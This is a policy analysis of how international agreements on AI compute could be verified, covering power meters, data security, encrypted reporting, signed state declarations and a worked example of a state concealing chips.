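Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so declaring their addresses reveals little. Declaring small sites, or the chips and customers inside large ones, reveals more. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

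A live feed makes the tradeoff worse. Hourly power readings from one site produce 8,760 numbers a year. If the site's load rose from 60% to 95% of capacity and stayed there for ten weeks, a rival could guess when a large training run had started and finished. The meter could instead process its readings on site and send only each month's peak, the figure a verifier needs to estimate the number of chips.

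A one-way link would keep attackers from using the channel to get into the host's systems. One design puts a light source at the host's end of an optical fiber and only a light detector at the other end, so nothing can travel back. The verifier then can't acknowledge a report or ask for a missing one, so the meter must number its reports and send each one several times. Inspectors must also bring software updates in person. Location checks don't work over a one-way link, because the verifier must send the chip a random number and time the reply. A host might accept location checks only for chips that are already connected to the internet.

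Delayed release protects information that loses its value quickly. Each day, the meter could send a cryptographic commitment to that day's data, then send the data itself 30 days later, so a rival would learn about a training run a month late. The meter could still send an immediate alert when a reading passed an agreed level, so the verifier would keep its early warning.

### Integrity

The receiving state needs to know that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it. Nuclear sensors sign their data for this reason, but a signature is reliable only if the key is well protected. The host also benefits from protecting the key, because anyone who stole it could forge a reading that showed the host over its limit.

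A rival would have little reason to trust the counters already built into AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them the weakest of three ways to measure a chip's computation when the operator is hostile. They were designed for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. The verifier should therefore check the counters against a meter that the operator doesn't control.

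### Availability

A feed with two independent routes, such as a cable and a satellite link, would rarely stop by accident. If each route fails 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, both are down together for less than an hour a year. With fewer accidental interruptions, any that occur are stronger evidence that someone cut the feed deliberately. But a second route doesn't help if the host's government orders the site to disconnect.

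The host also needs to be sure that the monitoring equipment can't shut down its data center. A current sensor that clamps around a power cable is safer than one wired into the circuit, because the power keeps flowing even if the sensor fails.

### Who builds and holds the equipment

| Arrangement | Closest example | What the host fears | What the receiving state fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip vendor runs it | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | The vendor's government sees the data or demands a hidden function | The vendor protects its customers |
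| The host runs it | EU data center returns | Very little | The host falsifies the data |
| Both sides build and check it | The IAEA's joint-use instruments | The other side has hidden a flaw | The same |
| A third party runs it | The certified operator that CSET proposes for location checks | The third party leaks data or favors the other side | The same |

A vendor could start soonest because it already has software on the chips. But most AI chips come from American companies, so a vendor-run system would give those companies Chinese data. If the host ran the system instead, it could influence the data. China's city air readings were unreliable for this reason while local officials could influence them.

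Joint construction takes the most work, but it is the only one of the four arrangements in which each side can check the equipment for itself. In the version Harack and colleagues outline, states would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers and build a separate data center whose hardware and code all sides had checked. This shared site could run computations on secret data without exposing it. Harack and colleagues think states couldn't verify compliance with data center rules this way today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

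Sensors and storage don't need the same owner. The host and its rival can build a power meter together, because it is simple enough for both to take apart. A third party is more useful for storing the data, since either side could object to the other holding the only copy.

### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales to China. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips, as well as unnamed American AI experts who believed Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace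 watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked Nvidia for proof.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a built-in off switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the design, and the chip made users trust their systems less. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with "find my phone" features, which are optional and under the user's control.

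The security argument is strong against a hidden off switch but weaker against location checks, which can confirm roughly where a chip is without being able to disable it. Nvidia's emphasis on user control also became less convincing fifteen months after the summons, when the company announced that it would require overseas "neoclouds" to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement doesn't show that the H20 had a secret function, and the Chinese regulator may have had commercial or political motives as well as technical ones.

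Nvidia could hardly have proved conclusively that the H20 had no hidden functions. The H100, a chip from the same family, has 80 billion transistors, and showing that none of them serves a hidden purpose is much harder than finding one that does. Even a perfect examination of one chip would leave doubts about the next shipment. A separate power meter built by both sides would avoid this problem because neither would have to rely on a rival's processor to monitor itself.

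American export policy makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept joint monitoring. The Chip Security Act, the bill the regulator had in mind, was only a proposal in 2025, yet it cast suspicion on chips already for sale. When Congress moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials could easily see a treaty's location checks as another form of the same policy.

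### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof equipment

Ansari argues that compute agreements should aim for tamper-evident equipment, the standard behind IAEA verification. Such equipment only has to make an intrusion visible afterwards, as a broken seal does, whereas tamper-proof equipment would have to keep every intruder out. This aim is sensible because a government that has a device in its own territory can spend years and large sums trying to open it.

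The record of commercial processors is also a reason for caution. Many include a secure area meant to protect data even from the machine's owner, but researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are. The table shows those that matter most for an inventory.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection; rough power monitoring | Usable now |
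| Chip registry; location checks by software | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Tamper-resistant location checks; counters on the chip that measure computation | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely on meters, registries and inspectors.

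Some designs for the more ambitious hardware would put each chip in a sealed enclosure that erases the chip's keys or permanently disables it if someone breaks in. The host could lose chips to accidental triggers. If one enclosure in a thousand were triggered by accident each year, a site with 60,000 chips would lose 60 of them annually. A false alarm from a tamper-evident meter would require only an inspector's visit.

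Tamper evidence works only if someone checks it. If inspectors checked a passive seal every 90 days, a cheater could have almost three months before they noticed it was broken. Electronic seals that report tampering immediately, or visits at random times, would shorten that period.

### Attacks on the OPCW and the IAEA

Spies have already targeted the bodies that verify treaties. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers that April for trying to hack the OPCW. They had parked a rental car beside the organization's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the trunk for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. Dutch officials said the men had also planned to travel to a Swiss laboratory that analyzes samples for the OPCW. Russia denied the accusation. The Dutch had interrupted the operation, and there is no public evidence that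 it exposed any declarations.

The known breaches at the IAEA were less serious. In November 2012 the agency confirmed that hackers had taken information from an old server, after a group published contact details for more than 100 nuclear experts. In October 2013 it disclosed that malware had infected some computers in shared areas of its Vienna headquarters, and that data on visitors' USB drives might have been exposed. The agency said its internal network was unaffected.

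In each case the attackers targeted something at the edge of the organization, such as a wireless network, a retired server or a public computer. A compute verifier would have more such points to protect, including hundreds of metering devices, their network links and the laptops that inspectors carry between sites. USB drives need particular care because some states have used them to deliver nuclear declarations.

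### What a central database would be worth to a thief

A complete compute database would show where the world's AI chips are, who owns and rents them, and which power supplies they depend on. Military planners would want this information. Smugglers could use it to find warehouses full of idle chips, and traders could use it to learn about chip sales before the designers published their results.

A copy of the electronic inventory would be easy to carry away. At 200 bytes per chip, records for 20 million chips would take up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB drive. Printed at 50 records to a page, they would fill 400,000 pages.

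Split storage would make a single break-in useless. Suppose a site holds 45,000 chips. In thousands, the host picks a random number, say 13, and calculates

y = 45 + 13x

for x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 58, 71 and 84. It gives one to the verifier, one to a neutral organization and keeps the third. Any two of the numbers determine the line, and the line meets the axis at 45. One number by itself fits many different lines. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all.)

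If a thief had a 10% chance of breaking into each of the three organizations, the chance of getting at least two shares would be 2.8%. This assumes the break-ins are independent, so the organizations shouldn't all use the same software. The verifier and the neutral organization could still open the record together if the host refused, which matters because a refusal is most likely when the host has something to hide. But they could also open it without good reason, so the host would have to trust them not to collude.

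### How long the encryption has to last

The IAEA's portal and the OPCW's exchange system depend on public-key encryption, as would a compute feed. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later if the encryption is broken. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

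Old chip counts would be of limited use to a spy because inventories change quickly, but site plans, power connections and the locations of military data centers could stay sensitive for decades. If a site plan must stay secret for 15 years and the parties need three years to replace their encryption, the current encryption has to resist attack for 18 years to protect the last plan sent before the change.

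That is a lot to ask after the past few months. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

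Both the government and the companies recommend moving to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The new weaknesses do not affect the standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An earlier executive order had already moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

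Post-quantum methods may also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no systems in use were affected. In late November the company published a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. Independent cryptographers noted that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Even so, Otto reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

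A compute agreement should therefore make its cryptography replaceable, although this is difficult when equipment is sealed. Ansari points out that when a cryptographic method is built into the circuits of a processor's secure area, replacing the method means replacing the hardware. Remote updates would be more convenient, but they would require an inbound connection, which a one-way link is meant to prevent. The parties could instead put the cryptography in a small module that inspectors from both sides replace together on a scheduled visit.

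Rivals would also have to agree on which encryption methods to trust. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the algorithms with undisclosed weaknesses have not been named, and that many cryptographers distrust the NSA even though it has been the most useful source of technical information. China has more reason for suspicion, since the US government knows about the weaknesses. The parties could encrypt each report twice, once with an American method and once with a Chinese one, so that a spy would have to break both.

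Unlike broken encryption, a broken signature scheme would not expose old reports, but someone could forge a declaration with an old date, and a state could disown a real one by calling it a forgery. Pedersen commitments, the sealed counts that a verifier can add up, have a similar weakness. A powerful enough quantum computer would not reveal the sealed number, but it would let the state that made the commitment open it to a different number. The verifier could limit the damage by having the state seal the same records with a second method.

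Switching to better encryption doesn't protect copies that spies have already made. The surest way to protect long-lived secrets is to keep them off the network. Frequent chip counts could go over the feed, while site plans could stay at the data center for inspectors to read or go to the verifier by courier.

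## Whether automated reporting can replace declarations signed by states

Automated reporting can replace part of what a signed declaration does. Meters and software are good at supplying figures for running chips and at reporting quickly, possibly every day. But their reports can carry legal responsibility only if a government signs for what the instruments cover.

### Supplying the numbers

Software can already read the types and serial numbers of running chips, so an official who retyped them would only add mistakes.

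Automated reporting misses chips that send no data, including those still waiting to be installed and those in any cluster that its owner never connected to the reporting system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements and expect most existing chips to come under monitoring because states declare them on joining. They report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for, so nobody could attach sensors to them.

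### Setting the timing

A feed is much faster than an annual return, but it doesn't settle every question of timing.

An inventory needs a closing time, and chips in transit at that moment appear in no site's feed. Someone has to declare them.

Sensors can't give advance notice of a transfer. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states would announce every planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve it. In an emergency, a state could move chips first and report the transfer as soon as practicable.

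The draft agreement combines these transfer notices with periodic filings. States would file a register of their chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. If the stock of chips grew by the illustrative 3% a month, it would be about 9% above the registered total just before each update. The notices would let the verifier account for much of that difference.

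### What a signature adds

A sensor covers only the equipment it is attached to. A government that signs a complete list also asserts that it has no other equipment to list, and installing more sensors cannot replace that assertion.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has long applied to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. A resolution that the IAEA's General Conference adopted in September 2024 notes that such agreements should provide for checks on the "correctness and completeness" of declarations. The resolution shows how member states understand the agreements, though it isn't a treaty.

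A signature doesn't prove that the list is complete. According to the same resolution, for 2023 the agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 74 of the states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. By September 2024, 143 states and other parties had an Additional Protocol in force, so for many of them signing had not yet been enough for the agency to reach that conclusion.

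A signed declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to test. If a government declares 80,000 chips and an inspector finds 85,000, the declaration was false. A government that had only provided an automated feed showing 80,000 could reply that nobody had connected the other 5,000. It might have broken a rule about connecting chips, but it would not have lied about the total.

A declaration can also cover things that produce no signal for an automated system to report. Under the Additional Protocol, states declare their general plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. A compute declaration could likewise include chips on order.

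Finally, a false declaration is a breach by the state, whereas a meter reading can be false without anyone having lied. The draft agreement lists falsified declarations among the violations that whistleblowers would be protected for reporting.

### Making the feed the state's own statement

Supporters of automatic reporting could reply that a treaty can give legal force to whatever its parties choose, so it could make the feed itself the state's declaration. This is a good reply, and certified emissions reports already come close to it. But the treaty would need careful wording, perhaps along these lines:

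1. "Data from the instruments in Annex A are a declaration by the Party unless it corrects them within 14 days."
2. "The Party declares that these instruments cover every cluster of AI chips above the agreed size under its jurisdiction."
3. "A Party breaches this article if it knowingly lets false data stand, or fails to report or repair a fault in the agreed time."
4. "A Party is not liable for data that others falsified, provided that it reports the falsification promptly on discovering it."

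Automated reporting can replace the signed figures in a state's declaration, but the state would still have to sign a statement that the instruments cover all the compute it must declare. Only a government can make that statement, and it would have to repeat it whenever someone might have opened a new site.

The other difficulty is deciding whether a state is liable for automated readings. A state that had to answer for every reading would be responsible for a device that its rival may have helped build and might know how to corrupt, but if it answered for none, the feed would be little more than a courtesy. The IAEA resolution stresses the distinction between legal obligations and voluntary measures, which mattered when Iran removed cameras that only a political deal covered.

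The sample wording avoids both extremes by making the state liable for its own conduct, meaning what it knew, reported and repaired. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests that an agreement could define a state's refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, so nobody would have to prove that the state was hiding anything. An agreement could treat a meter that stays broken past its repair deadline the same way.

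### What existing proposals rely on

None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare relies on automated feeds alone. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Five include electricity monitoring, and five include reports on how operators use their chips. The table covers four of the eight proposals.

| Proposal | Feeds | Declarations | Inspections and human sources | Readiness, in its authors' judgment |
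|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Power, heat and network sensors; later, mechanisms on the chips | Chip register, transfer notices, workloads | Continuous on-site checks; challenge inspections | Technically sufficient today; secure on-chip mechanisms need two to five years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Security cameras; later, timed pings | Registries of where chips are and what they do | Counts of a random sample of chips | Registries and counts in under a year; pings in two to four years |
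| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Chip security features, network taps, power sensors | Uses of large-scale compute | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, intelligence | Human sources are the most readily available; the technical methods need more research |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification devices in data centers | Chip registry | On-site and challenge inspections | Data center rules not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |

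The judgments of readiness conflict less than they seem to, since they rest on different assumptions. The draft agreement's judgment is the most optimistic because the agreement would put inspectors inside data centers from the start. Scher and Thiergart explicitly argue that such physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues set a harder test by assuming that developers will be able to split training across distant sites with little loss, and that the rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

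*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the most ambitious use of automatic data, as part of a system with six layers. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so the system could still work if one failed. But verifiers would still use the technical data largely to check operators' declarations. For example, a network tap could reveal that a cluster was training a model when its operator had reported only inference. Without the operator's report, an analyst would have to work out from the traffic alone what the cluster was doing.

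Scher and Thiergart propose checking what chips are doing through chip-use registries, in which operators record each job. For a training run, the record would include the data, the settings and saved copies of the model, so that a verifier could repeat short segments in a data center both sides trusted. The operator would then add up the confirmed work to show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. They think operators could start keeping registries within a year, but that re-running the work could take one to five years to develop.

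Compute accounting leaves little room for error. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. By its figures, a run of that size would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or about two years on 16 H100s. A site with 80,000 H100s has 57.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator would have to account for 99.5% of them to rule out a single forbidden run.

Ordinary training practices can also create gaps larger than that. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations might use 1.5 × 10^25. The difference would be enough for five runs at the draft agreement's limit.

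Work published in 2026 adds practical detail and some caution. Ansari finds that international proposals are still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage and depend on technical mechanisms that aren't yet good enough. IAPS would begin with export controls, using methods such as remote video inspections and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Governments could then learn whether these methods work before relying on them in a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation, and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

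In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries could use such a channel to ask about a discrepancy, but it does not oblige them to declare anything. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks.

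### One concealment under three designs

Suppose a declared site has 60,000 H100s and draws about 100 MW. In January, dealers deliver another 25,000 to its owner. On February 1, with the government's knowledge, the owner installs 20,000 of them at the site and 5,000 in an unmarked building in another city.

The verifier could be working under any of three designs:

- Annual declaration only: the government files by March 31, describing its chips on the previous December 31.
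- Feed only: meters and software at declared sites report every day.
- Feed plus reconciliation: the same feed operates, and within 15 days of the end of each quarter an official signs a statement accounting for every chip the state held, received or gave up.

In each case, dealers report their sales to the verifier every quarter.

| | Annual declaration only | Feed only | Feed plus signed reconciliation |
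|---|---|---|---|
| When the verifier learns of the 20,000 chips | After 14 months | Within about a day | Within about a day |
| What happens to the hidden 5,000 | The next return conflicts with sales records after 14 months | Sales records show a gap, but nobody has to explain it | The government must sign an explanation within 73 days |
| If the owner smuggled in the 5,000 | No conflict with sales records | No conflict with sales records | No conflict with sales records |
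| If someone finds the building later | The government has lied, once a return omits it | The government has made no false statement | The government has lied, once a quarterly statement omits it |
| What the state discloses | One set of site totals a year | Daily activity at each site | Quarterly totals and whatever feed data the parties agree on |

The annual design is slow because the return due that March describes the previous December and so correctly omits all 25,000 chips. The verifier has the dealers' figures by the spring but has nothing to compare them with until the following year.

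With a feed, the verifier sees the site's power demand rise by about 34 MW and 20,000 new serial numbers appear. Once the dealers report, the verifier also sees that 5,000 chips haven't appeared anywhere. Owners often store chips for months before installing them, which could be an innocent explanation for the gap, but under this design nobody has to state whether it is the right one.

The quarterly statement forces the government to choose an explanation, and each choice is open to a different check.

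| What the government could write | How the verifier could test it |
|---|---|
| All 25,000 chips are at the declared site | The software lists 80,000 chips there, not 85,000, and the site draws about 8 MW less than it should |
| The 5,000 are in a warehouse | Inspectors count them |
| The owner sold them abroad | The other country's records show no arrival |
| The dealers never delivered them | The dealers have a delivery record |
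| The owner scrapped them | Nobody can produce a certificate of destruction |

The check on scrapped chips works only if the agreement requires certificates of destruction. The draft agreement requires them, and it treats broken chips as working until its technical body has arranged certification of their destruction.

The feed and the signed statement therefore strengthen each other. The statement requires the government to say whether all 25,000 chips are at the declared site, and the feed can reveal a false answer before anyone goes there to count.

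All three designs fail if the chips were smuggled, because the verifier has no sales records to check the government's claims against. The hidden building would draw about 5 to 8 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may not reveal smaller ones. In the test they cite, an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The verifier would probably have to depend on an informant or an intelligence agency. The signed statement would still matter in that case, because the government could not say that it had forgotten to connect a building to the feed.

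The combined design need not reveal more than the feed-only design. Since the signed statement supplies the totals, the feed could consist of monthly peaks, alerts when the number of chips changes, and sealed records for inspectors to open later. An annual declaration alone would still reveal the least, which is an advantage for states that fear espionage more than cheating.

### Rules for running the combined design

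The operator should correct errors in its own chip records, the verifier should correct faults in its instruments, and only the national authority should amend a signed statement. Each should leave the old entry in place and add the correction beside it, with the date and the reason.

If a state reports an error before anyone asks about it, the correction should carry no penalty, or operators will have a reason to hide their mistakes. A correction made after inspectors announce a visit should not cancel the inspection.

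The draft agreement suggests how long a discrepancy can remain unresolved, since a state would have to acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Serial numbers should make such short deadlines workable for chips. The limits below use the draft's deadlines and its 16-chip threshold for monitoring, and the other figures are illustrative.

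| Discrepancy | Time to explain it | If the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Until the next quarterly statement | Inspectors look into it on their next routine visit |
| 17 to 1,000 | Five days | Inspectors visit within a week |
| More than 1,000 | Five days, with an acknowledgement in 36 hours | Inspectors gain access within 24 hours |
| The same serial number at two sites | Five days | Inspectors check both sites on the same day |

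One lesson of the THORP leak is that a named official should sign each explanation of a discrepancy. While a large discrepancy is unresolved, the verifier should count the disputed chips toward the state's limit.

Small discrepancies also need to be added up across sites and quarters. Otherwise, an owner could remove 16 chips from each of 40 sites every quarter and collect 2,560 in a year without triggering a prompt inspection.

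Inspections should follow automatically when a deadline passes. Under the draft agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Automatic triggers would remove that veto. States would want protection from harassment in return, and the draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country could provide it. Routine visits should not count toward the cap.

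Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose the government claims that all 25,000 are at the declared site, but a fifth are elsewhere. If inspectors picked ten at random from the dealers' list and asked to see them, they would have an 89% chance of picking at least one missing chip. IAPS suggests a related check for export controls, in which users must return chips at short notice. This should work well against an owner who has sold the chips, but one who has only hidden them could fetch those requested.

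Under these rules, the government would sign its false statement by April 15, and the verifier would query it the next day. The explanation would be due on April 21, and inspectors could enter the site on April 22, 80 days after the owner hid the chips.

That is fast enough to enforce a limit on the number of chips, but not a ban on large training runs. Under the draft agreement's assumptions about chip speed, 5,000 H100s working together could reach its limit of 10^24 operations in about 56 hours. The run could finish before the state's five days to explain were up, even if the verifier noticed the missing chips on the day the owner switched them on.
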